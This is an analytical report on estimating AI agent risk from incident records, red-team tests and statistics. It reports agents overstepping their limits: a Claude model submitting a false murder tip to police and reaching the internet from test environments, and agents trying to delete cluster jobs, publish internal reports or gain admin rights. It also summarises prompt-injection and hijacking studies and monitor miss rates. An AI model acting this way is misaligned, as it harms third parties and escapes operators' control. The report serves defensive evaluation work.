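Incident records also show exposure, because they cover actions that went wrong outside planned tests of the controls. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four categories of cases, in which Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, or worked around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state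 and local government agencies in the United States.

In the best-documented case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

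The instructions, like a scripted hook, covered only what their author had foreseen. The case also shows that exposure depends on the task. An agent that edits code in one repository has few chances to mislead the police, but one sent to random web pages will eventually reach a page where an ordinary action has serious consequences.

The police website treated the tip as spam, and it never reached a homicide investigator. Anthropic described the cases it had identified so far as having minimal real-world impact. In this case, the impact was small partly because of a filter that Anthropic neither ran nor tested. A risk estimate based on the recorded outcome would rate the incident as almost harmless, but the same action on a site with a weaker filter could have wasted investigators' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person.

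### Delays and missing denominators

Anthropic told the police that it had discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The company notified them on 7 October, nine days later. The police department called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

The delay matters for estimating risk as well as for the people affected. A count Anthropic made at the end of August would have missed this incident. If discovery takes this long, the most recent months in any incident record will look safer than they were. Anthropic allows for this in its report with the phrase "identified to date", since further review may find more cases.

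Incident counts also depend on where people look. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have gained internet access. Anthropic found three incidents in which a model reached the open internet from a test environment, or about one per 47,000 runs. By September Anthropic had searched about 481 million transcripts and the count had risen to four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, which gives an apparent rate of about one per 120 million transcripts.

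The July review covered only runs with a possible route to the internet, while the later search covered far more transcripts, many of which probably offered no such route. The 2,500-fold drop in the incident rate therefore does not mean that Claude became that much safer over the summer. A better denominator for measuring exposure is the number of opportunities to cause the harm in question. The rate also depends on how incidents are counted. One of the four models attacked the same company's website in four separate runs, which could count as one incident or four.

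The four cases were not independent either, because all of them occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner. The report on them attributed them to a misconfiguration that left Claude connected to the internet, although it had been told it was in a simulation without access. This is a common-cause failure, which a rate per transcript would hide. The same fault could cause repeated incidents for another team, but a correctly isolated test environment would greatly reduce the exposure. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards that come with released products, so the incidents can't be used to estimate how often those safeguards fail.

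### Attempts and incidents that nobody counts

A measure of exposure should include dangerous attempts that a control stopped, which a record of completed harm leaves out. Anthropic's August announcement describes three such attempts from its own staff's work. One agent tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of specialised processors. Another tried to publish an internal report on a public code-sharing site after an upload failed. A third, asked to set up read-only access to billing data, tried to obtain a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked all three attempts, and they caused no loss.

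Block counts alone are a poor substitute for that measure because they include false alarms. At Gusto, about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May contained at least one denial by auto mode, which the company's engineers took as evidence that the classifier was useful. But at the 0.4% false-alarm rate from March, a session of 26 harmless tool calls would have about a 10% chance of a mistaken denial, if false alarms occur independently. The Gusto figure could therefore reflect many dangerous attempts or almost none, and someone would have to read the blocked actions to find out which.

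Public catalogues have a different selection bias, because they contain only incidents that somebody noticed. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, maintained by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, scores incidents for overreach and deception and lists 25 that involved both. None of the agents took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had applied it. But an agent that erased the evidence would probably not be in the catalogue, so the absence of such cases is weak evidence that they don't happen.

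Many of the recorded incidents come from evaluations, where agents may behave differently than in production. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six handled comparable situations worse in safety evaluations than in production. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation substantially improved or worsened its performance, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. Evaluation incidents may therefore overstate how often agents attempt similar actions in real use, but the gap varied between models, so there is no general correction factor.

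Policy changes can also raise or lower the number of recorded incidents without any change in the agents. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that the White House now requires disclosure, which may reveal cases that companies would once have kept private. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. Incidents on real websites should become rarer in those evaluations, but only because the agents can no longer reach the sites.

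## What red-team tests measure

In a red-team test, people or programs attack an agent on purpose, whereas incident records cover only attacks and accidents that somebody noticed. The testers report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that reach their goal. That rate depends heavily on the attacker. In results Anthropic published in September 2026, one automated attacker succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Claude Opus 5, and a stronger version succeeded in 90.93% on the same 40 coding scenarios.

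Before using a red-team result to estimate residual risk, an analyst needs to know whether the attacker could revise its attacks, how many attempts it had and which controls were running. The analyst also needs to know whether the attacker had to hijack the agent or the test began with an agent that was already misbehaving.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed test replays a stored collection of attacks, so it is easy to repeat and to run on many models. Real attackers, however, can use attacks outside that collection. In an adaptive test, the attackers study the system being tested and revise the attacks that fail.

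*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of known and new attacks on an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of them hijacked it 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for this particular model, using some tasks to write them and others to test them. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target's environment. CAISI concluded that tests have to adapt to each new system.

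Anthropic's coding test falls between a fixed test and an adaptive one. The attacker is Shade, a program from the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan trained the first version on the 40 test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against newer ones, so it had adapted to the scenarios but not to Opus 5. The stronger version trained for longer and on more varied attacks, again using the test scenarios. Anthropic considers this a highly permissive test because real attackers seldom know the exact deployment they are attacking, but it plans to make the stronger version its main coding benchmark.

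The 90.93% is therefore a poor forecast of what an ordinary attacker would achieve, but it shows that the earlier 2.68% reflected one attacker's limits as well as the model's strength.

### A public competition with 272,000 attempts

Human attackers can improvise in ways that a trained program may not. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. In each of 41 scenarios, the agent had an ordinary task, such as checking email or fixing a bug, and the participant wrote text that the agent would read while doing it. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if it made the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final answer.

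Participants made 8,648 successful attacks, including at least one against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Overall, 3.2% of attempts succeeded. But participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634, of which 12.8% succeeded. The 3.2% rate includes every early draft as a failed attack, while the 12.8% rate excludes most of the drafts that participants gave up on.

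Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability within a single turn. Participants could read the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, and real attackers usually lack both advantages. But the concealment rule lowers the measured rate, because an attack counted as a failure if the agent sent data to an attacker and then mentioned it in its answer. The results therefore probably overestimate how often hidden attacks succeed, but they are not an upper bound for all harmful attacks.

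Participants also chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. The organisers hid the models' names, and most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, so uneven effort probably doesn't explain a seventeen-fold difference between the best and worst models, though it could easily explain smaller differences.

Later tests showed that an attack's success on other models depends partly on which model it was developed against. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. A fixed test built from attacks on a less robust model can therefore make a more robust model look safer than it is.

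Gray Swan builds a fixed benchmark from competition attacks that worked on several models. Models that participants had targeted tend to do worse on it, because some of the attacks were written for them. Anthropic's September results leave those models out to make the comparison fairer. The remaining models still have an advantage because no participant had tried to break them, and a determined attacker could remove that advantage.

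### One attempt or many

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. This calculation can be compared with the results of published tests.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives July results from Gray Swan's benchmark. The September figures come from a larger version of that benchmark. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from an older Gray Swan benchmark. The coding figures for Opus 4.5 come from Anthropic, which used an earlier Shade attacker. The table's last column applies the formula to each single-attempt rate.

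| Model and test | Attempts | Success with one attempt | Success within all attempts | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, July benchmark | 15 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July benchmark | 15 | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, September benchmark | 15 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 10 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 100 | 4.7% | 63% | 99.2% |
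| Claude Opus 4.5, coding attacks | 200 | 0.3% | 10.0% | 45.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five CAISI tasks | 25 | 57% | 80% | over 99.9% |

The formula's prediction is too high in every row, and the gap is widest where attackers had many attempts. This is likely because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that attacks never succeed in 37% of scenarios, and that each attempt in the rest has a 7.5% chance of success. The average single-attempt success rate would then be 4.7%, and attackers would succeed in 34% of scenarios within 10 attempts and 63% within 100. These rates almost exactly match the published ones for Opus 4.5. Real scenarios probably vary more gradually in difficulty, and other mixes of difficulty could produce the same rates.

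Because some scenarios are harder to attack than others, the results of repeated attempts on the same scenario are correlated, much as varying difficulty correlates the misses of two layers. A scenario that has withstood 50 attacks is probably one of the harder ones, so the next 50 attacks on it are less likely to succeed than average.

An attacker who learns from failures could succeed in more scenarios than the formula predicts, because later attempts would be better than earlier ones. The Shade attacker in the coding test on Opus 4.5 could refine its attacks over 200 attempts, but it still succeeded in far fewer scenarios than predicted, apparently because differences between scenarios affected the results more than learning did.

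The lower average is not very reassuring, because a team's agent may work in one of the weak settings. In the two-group example, an attacker who made 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed in a weak setting, but the same attacks would fail in a strong one.

The average success rate also doesn't measure how much harm each success would do. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. Attempts to make the agent run a malicious program often succeeded, while attempts to steal large amounts of data succeeded less often but would do great damage when they worked. Multiplying one average success rate by one average loss would miss how success rate and damage vary together across tasks.

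### Counting attempts or scenarios

A test with repeated attempts can measure the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. In July the first Shade attacker made 200 attempts on each of the 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5, it succeeded in 0.56% of attempts, or about 45 out of 8,000, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 scenarios, nearly a third of the total.

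The difference between success per attempt and success per scenario matters when judging a safeguard. In September the stronger attacker was tested against Opus 5 with and without the probes that scan tool outputs for injected instructions. The probes cut successful attempts from 90.93% to 18.21%, so they would help considerably against an attacker with one attempt. But with 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios.

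Outside a test, repeated attempts are risky for the attacker because each failure gives the defender a chance to notice. Anthropic makes this point about its own figures. But an attacker doesn't have to target the same person repeatedly. If 10,000 agents read a web page containing a planted instruction and each has a 0.2% chance of following it, the attacker can expect about 20 successes from that page. The single-attempt rate then gives each user's risk, while total exposure depends on how many agents visit the page.

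### Which model and controls were running

Claude Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, but by then Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and hundreds of attacks to the benchmark. The September runs also included classifiers that detect possible misuse in areas such as cybersecurity and can pass a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Fable 5.1, which was new in September, had rates of 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% within 15. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it covers.

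In the coding test, a safeguard against one kind of misuse apparently made the product more vulnerable to prompt injection, because it passed requests to an older, less robust model. The first Shade attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.56% of attempts in July, without this fallback, and in 2.68% in September, when Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests. The rate for Fable 5.1 was 9.26%, but we can learn little about Fable 5.1 from it because Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests.

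No attack succeeded on the requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, even with the stronger attacker. However, Fable 5.1 answered only the requests that the classifier let through, and those may have contained the weaker attacks. Their success rate therefore cannot be used to estimate how often attacks would have succeeded if Fable 5.1 had answered every request.

Minor settings can also affect the results. Gray Swan found that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had let the model reason before acting. In tests where Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen, the rate without thinking was 0.39% in July and 3.57% in September, after the correction. The September runs also included the fallback, so the correction may not explain the whole increase.

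Attack success also depends on the kind of work the agent does. Most successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in the September benchmark came from tasks that used a graphical interface. The success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1% for those tasks and 0.3% for coding. The gap was wider for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reported success rates within 200 attempts of zero in a coding environment and 78.6% on a graphical interface, or 57.1% with safeguards. A coding agent that also controls a browser needs a separate estimate for each activity.

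### Attacks on the whole stack

Testing the model alone leaves out the controls a user would have, but testing those controls separately can also mislead, as Alotaibi and Ahmed found with chat safeguards. Anthropic therefore commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to attack agents with their permission systems running. The company ran 72 prompt injection scenarios, which Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. The attacks could have led to data theft, fraud or stolen passwords.

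| Agent and model | Reviewer off | Reviewer on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with three Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Few attacks on the Claude models succeeded even without auto mode, so the zero that Anthropic presents as evidence for auto mode is weak evidence. If all three models faced the full 720 attempts with permission checks bypassed, the 0.09% success rate is about two successes out of 2,160. Codex's Auto-review reduced successes from about 137 to 42, so it did prevent harm, though many attacks still succeeded. The results are good evidence that these Claude models resisted these attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but they don't show which product has the better reviewer.

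Several other details limit the comparison. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and did not adapt them to auto mode or Auto-review for the reported test. Both agents used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions. Anthropic says the results measure the underlying models more than the full set of protections. The test used versions from July, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results in August.

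Even if no attack succeeds in a test, the same kinds of attack could still succeed at a low rate. An outside researcher reported in August 2026 that a different attack on auto mode frequently succeeded.

Anthropic's browser tests used Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that can operate a web browser, in 129 environments with ten attempts each. In July, attacks against the older Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.08% with auto mode, or roughly 406 successes against one. The safeguards clearly caused this drop. But auto mode combines the injection probes with the action classifier, and the published rates do not separate their effects. The tests also covered browser tasks rather than shell commands.

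### Tests that begin with a dangerous action

In the Trajectory Labs test, an attack had to persuade the agent to attempt a dangerous action before any control could be tested. Other tests skip that step. Commey scripted attacks as if the attacker already controlled the agent, and Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks directly into records of coding sessions. Such tests measure how often the controls miss an attempted dangerous action, but not how often the agent would refuse to attempt one.

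The 7% miss rate in Apollo's pilot is compatible with zero successful attacks in the Trajectory Labs test. If an agent almost never follows injected instructions, few attacks will succeed even when the classifier misses 7% of the resulting actions. The attack success rate is therefore not the classifier's miss rate. Some evaluations instead test oversight against an uncooperative model that tries to get harmful actions past its monitors.

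The two-week Apollo pilot also involved finding weaknesses, fixing them and testing again. Its attacks covered data theft, threats to safety and a broad range of other failures. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, for example by telling it whether a repository was public, Apollo tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never had access to.

That separate set matters because a developer can fix the examples it has seen without fixing the general weakness. The fall from 12% to 7% covers seen and unseen attacks together, but the gains and losses on the unseen ones give a rough estimate for those alone. If the old version missed 12 of every 100 unseen attacks, the new one would catch 6 of those 12 but miss nearly 2 that the old one caught, for a miss rate of about 7.8%. Most of the improvement would then have carried over to unseen attacks.

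Unseen attacks are still an easier test for the defender than an attacker who studies the repaired classifier and looks for its remaining gaps. The jump from 11% to 81% in CAISI's tests came from attacks written for the updated model. In its account of the pilot, Anthropic doesn't mention a comparable round of attacks designed around the fix.

### Recording what stopped an attack

An attack success rate counts all failed attacks alike, whether the model recognised the attack or the surrounding software blocked it. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) proposes a way to tell these cases apart. A gateway records everything that passes between the agent software and the model, and neither the attacker nor the agent can alter the record. A separate AI judge then uses the records to sort each run into one of four classes.

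| Outcome | Runs out of 900 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model did not carry out the harmful instructions | 451 | 50.1% |
| The model started but stopped by itself | 124 | 13.8% |
| The model complied, but the agent software blocked it | 82 | 9.1% |
| The attack succeeded | 243 | 27.0% |

The ordinary success rate is 27.0%. The other classes show that the model complied fully in 325 runs (36.1%) and that the software stopped only 82 of those, so it missed about 75% of the actions that reached it. Multiplying 36.1% by 75% gives the same 27%, but separating the two rates shows that the software controls stopped few of the attacks.

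The totals don't show the large differences between set-ups. In one combination of agent, model and attack, the model complied every time and the software blocked every attempt. The success rate was zero, the same as if the model had always refused, but the agent's protection depended entirely on the software. Overall, software blocks often failed because the model tried another route to the same result after being blocked. Han concludes that blocking works only when it covers all the equivalent routes.

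The October study used three agent programs, five models and three versions of an attack, with 20 runs of each combination. Han tuned the attack to produce a spread of outcomes, so the 27% success rate is not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. Attacks on Claude Code succeeded in 45% of runs, but it was running on other companies' models, so this rate does not measure Claude Code with Claude.

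Crediting either the model or the software with stopping an attack can also mislead, because the software affects what the model notices. The same five models refused 69% of attacks in one agent program, Hermes, but only 35% in another. Hermes labels messages from other agents as untrusted. When Han replaced that label with neutral wording for one combination of model and attack, the attack's success rate rose from zero to 60% over 20 runs. The method would have credited the original refusals to the model, although they depended on the software's label. Measuring what a control contributes still requires rerunning the test with it turned off.

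The results also depend on the judge's reliability. On 90 runs that a person had also classified, its classifications matched the person's about 94% of the time, and it identified every successful attack. Across all 900 runs, its two separate readings differed or failed to reach a verdict on 94, and people decided those. Han notes that judges easily confuse a model stopping by itself with the software blocking it. The success rate is therefore more reliable than the estimates of how much each layer contributed.

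## What a test with few or no failures can show

None of Trajectory Labs' 720 attacks succeeded against Claude Code in auto mode, but if the true success rate were one in a thousand, a test of that size would still produce no successes about half the time. Any test result is consistent with a range of true rates, and a confidence interval gives that range. If the test were repeated many times and a 95% confidence interval calculated each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

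For counts of failures, analysts often use the exact binomial interval, which excludes rates that would make the observed count very unlikely. In March the action classifier missed about 9 of 52 overeager actions. With a true miss rate of 8%, it would miss nine or more in only about one such test in forty, and with a rate of 30%, it would miss nine or fewer about as rarely. The interval therefore runs from about 8% to 30%. Anthropic published no intervals with its results, but they can be calculated from the counts.

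| What the classifier missed | Count | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions | 9 of 52 | 17% | 8% to 30% |
| Synthetic leaks | 57 of 1,000 | 5.7% | 4% to 7% |
| Commands planted in the tester study | 116 of 1,053 | 11.0% | 9% to 13% |

The first two intervals don't overlap, so the classifier's worse performance on overeager actions than on leaks probably isn't due to chance. But a team that used 17% in its estimate could be wrong by a factor of about two in either direction. Anthropic says the sample is small because each case requires Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone to capture and label it.

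The 6.6% miss rate for the classifier's first stage can't come from simply counting misses among the same 52 actions, since three misses would be 5.8% and four 7.7%. Anthropic may have averaged several runs. Averaging would smooth out variation in the model's answers but add no new actions, so uncertainty about other overeager actions would remain large.

### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

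(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a test has no failures in 300 trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, because when there are no failures the bound depends only on the number of trials.

The rule of three is a poor approximation for very small samples. Dhuri's gate blocked every forbidden request in the five runs that contained one. For those runs, the rule gives an upper bound of 60% on the gate's miss rate, while the exact formula gives 45%. Neither bound is much use, but because the gate compares requests with a fixed list, reading its code would be more informative than a few more runs.

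The bound also depends on the confidence level. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), a study of language models on school maths problems, reports an upper bound of 0.00053% for a model with no failures at an evaluation size of one million. The rule of three would give 0.0003%. The higher figure matches a 99.5% bound, which replaces the 3 in the formula with 5.3.

### Repeated attempts on the same scenario

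The rule gives an upper bound of about 0.4% for 720 independent attempts with no successes. But Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios and tried each one ten times. If an agent that resists an attack once will nearly always resist it again, the test provides only 72 independent pieces of evidence, and the bound rises to about 4%. A company that faces 1,000 comparable attacks a year could then expect up to about 40 successes, compared with about 4 under the lower bound.

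Statisticians often handle repeated trials by calculating an effective sample size:

effective trials = total trials / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

m is the number of attempts per scenario and ρ is the correlation between attempts on the same scenario. With ten attempts per scenario and a correlation of 0.4, the 720 attempts give about as much information as 157 independent ones, so the upper bound is near 1.9%. An analyst can't estimate the correlation from a test with no successes, and has to take it from other tests or report the bound at both extremes of the correlation.

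Ten attempts also give little information about any single scenario. An attack that worked 26% of the time would fail all ten attempts in about one test in twenty.

Running several models on the same scenarios doesn't solve the problem. The three Claude models that Anthropic reports on may have faced 2,160 attempts, but these covered only 72 scenarios. Even 2,160 independent attempts would have produced no successes about one time in seven if auto mode had left the attack success rate at the 0.09% measured without it.

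*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) applies traditional software reliability to language models. Zhao warns that ignoring dependence between conversations, which may for example share a user, a set of retrieved documents or an earlier message, makes intervals too narrow. Zhao recommends recording these links during testing so that an analyst can group related results later.

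### Two misses by a five-layer stack

Yang's rule layer and four model judges together missed 2 of 560 dangerous actions, or 0.36%. The exact confidence interval runs from about 0.04% to 1.3%, so its upper end is about thirty times its lower end. Yang therefore treats results from any stack with five or fewer joint misses only as bounds on the miss rate.

Even so, this interval is narrow enough to rule out the possibility that the five layers miss independently. Multiplying their miss rates, with requests for review counted as catches, predicts fewer than four joint misses per million dangerous actions. The lower end of the measured interval is more than a hundred times higher. The study therefore shows that multiplication gives a far too low joint miss rate for these five layers, but it does not establish how often the stack misses.

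A zero in a small part of the data can be much less informative. The collection that Yang's project had used to tune the rules contained only 129 dangerous actions. None got past both the rule layer and any one judge, which puts the upper bound on the joint miss rate at about 2.3%. In the full data, the rule layer and a Claude judge together missed 1.3% to 1.8% of dangerous actions, depending on the judge, so the zero is no evidence of better performance.

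### How many trials a low bound needs

Showing that failures are ten times rarer takes about ten times as many trials. The table uses a 95% upper bound on the failure rate and assumes that trials are independent.

| Upper bound on the failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
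| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |

A good system can also fail a test of the minimum size. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is ten times better than a target of 1 in 1,000 requires, but it still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 trials. A team that wants to be reasonably sure of passing has to plan a larger test that allows some failures.

Only dangerous actions count as trials when estimating a miss rate. Ten thousand ordinary tool calls provide a lot of evidence about false alarms but very little about misses. Even if a stack caught all of Yang's 560 dangerous actions, the result would support only a miss rate below about 0.5%. Synthetic actions are easier to produce in large numbers, but the bound then applies only to synthetic actions of that kind.

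Testing layers separately can establish a low combined miss rate with fewer actions than testing them together, but only if the layers are assumed to fail independently. If two layers each catch all of 300 dangerous actions, the upper bound on each layer's miss rate is 1%, and multiplying the two bounds gives 1 in 10,000. Testing the pair directly to that bound would take 30,000 actions. A test of 300 actions is far too small to check independence at such a low rate, which was Butler and Finelli's objection for software versions.

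### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that critical software is often required to be more reliable than anyone can demonstrate. They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that their discussions began with requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years on one machine and 340 years on a thousand.

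The international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical class of software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard also acknowledges how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

Few teams would require a coding agent to fail at most once in a billion hours, but even ordinary targets take a lot of testing to verify. Showing that the failure rate is at most one in N uses takes about 3N trials without a failure. A company that wants to expect no more than one failure in its next million uses would therefore need about three million failure-free trials first, three times the use it wants to cover.

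### Adding prior evidence

Bayesian methods can support a stronger claim than the tests alone by adding other evidence, such as the design of the system, a review of its code or tests of an earlier version. The analyst uses this evidence to set a prior, which is a probability for each possible failure rate, and then updates the prior with the test results.

The benefit depends on how much the prior adds. Suppose an analyst considers every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely beforehand. After n trials without failure, the 95% upper bound is still about 3/n, and the chance that the next n trials will also be free of failures is

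(n + 1) / (2n + 1)

which is close to one half. On this calculation, 720 clean independent attempts give roughly even odds that the next 720 will be clean.

A stronger prior can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after a review an analyst is 90% sure that a control fails once in 100,000 uses, and sees a 10% chance that a serious flaw makes it fail once in 100. After 300 clean trials, the probability of the flaw drops from 10% to about 0.5%. An analyst relying on testing alone would need 300,000 clean trials to establish an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 on the failure rate.

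The conclusion is fragile because the prior ruled out every rate between the two. If the possible flaw instead caused one failure in 10,000 uses, 300 clean trials would leave the probability that the flaw exists at almost 10%. Zhao lists conservative inference among the existing methods for handling incomplete prior knowledge. In this method, the analyst states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates the result for the least favourable prior consistent with them. This makes the claim safer but saves fewer tests.

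Bayesian methods also keep most of the ordinary assumptions. In the simple case, the test must sample tasks in the same proportions as real use and identify failures accurately, the system must stay the same, and trials must be independent. More complex models can relax these conditions if there is evidence about how reality departs from them. A code review may be strong prior evidence for a fixed-rule gate, but evidence from earlier versions of a model reviewer is weaker because an update can change its miss rate several-fold.

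### Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

Since 2025, several research groups have tried to estimate how often rare language model failures happen without simply waiting for them. Most of this work concerns single model answers, not a coding agent's tool calls, but it shows how much a better sampling method can reduce the testing needed.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how often a test can miss harmful answers if it checks only one answer per request. They put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when each was sampled randomly 10,000 times.

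They then used importance sampling, which draws answers from an altered model that misbehaves more often and corrects for the change:

estimated rate = average of (1 if harmful, 0 if not) × (probability under the original model / probability under the altered model)

A harmful answer that is 50 times more likely under the altered model than under the original counts as one fiftieth of a failure. Angell and colleagues found that their estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift a request's risk by orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to the risk of another.

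Splitting methods break a rare event into more common steps. If a run has a 10% chance of reaching each of five successive levels of severity, given that it reached the one before, its chance of reaching the fifth is 1 in 100,000. The sampler concentrates on runs that have already reached a high level. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. The method needs no access to a model's internals, so the study could include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the prompts came from an artificial distribution, and the paper warns against reading the results as rates in deployment.

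The gains are smaller in some harder tests. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) periodically copied promising partial answers and dropped others, adjusting the weights to keep the estimate unbiased. They used this method to estimate how often a very small model writes toxic stories. About a million direct samples gave a reference rate of 1.24 per 100,000. Their best version was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling. It used 14,336 samples per run and averaged 1.29 per 100,000 over 40 runs, but the standard deviation between runs was 2.00, larger than the rate, so a single run could be badly wrong.

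It also matters whether an estimator tends to guess too high or too low. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, in models with one to four layers. The method that did best overall when both kinds of error counted equally could do worse than one that tended to overestimate if underestimates were penalized heavily. A safety team may reasonably prefer an estimator that tends to overestimate, though it would raise more false alarms.

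### Forecasting from smaller tests and past use

Extrapolation can estimate rates beyond any in the sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each test query would produce a harmful answer. They fitted a line to the ten riskiest queries, on a scale where extreme-value theory predicts an approximately straight line, and extended it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the misuse settings they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases.

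These forecasts assume that the larger set of queries comes from the same source as the smaller one, and that nobody adapts their queries to the model. If both assumptions hold, the method can forecast failures that a small test would miss, but a tenfold error is large for a budget of expected losses.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply and counted misbehaviour to predict its rate after release. Across 60 combinations of model and type of misbehaviour, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases of one behaviour per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the simulation and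 the live system.

For GPT-5.4, a simpler forecast that assumed each rate would stay the same as for the previous model was about as accurate overall as the simulation. The simulation helped mainly where rates had changed by at least half, and was more accurate than the simpler forecast in 8 of 11 such categories.

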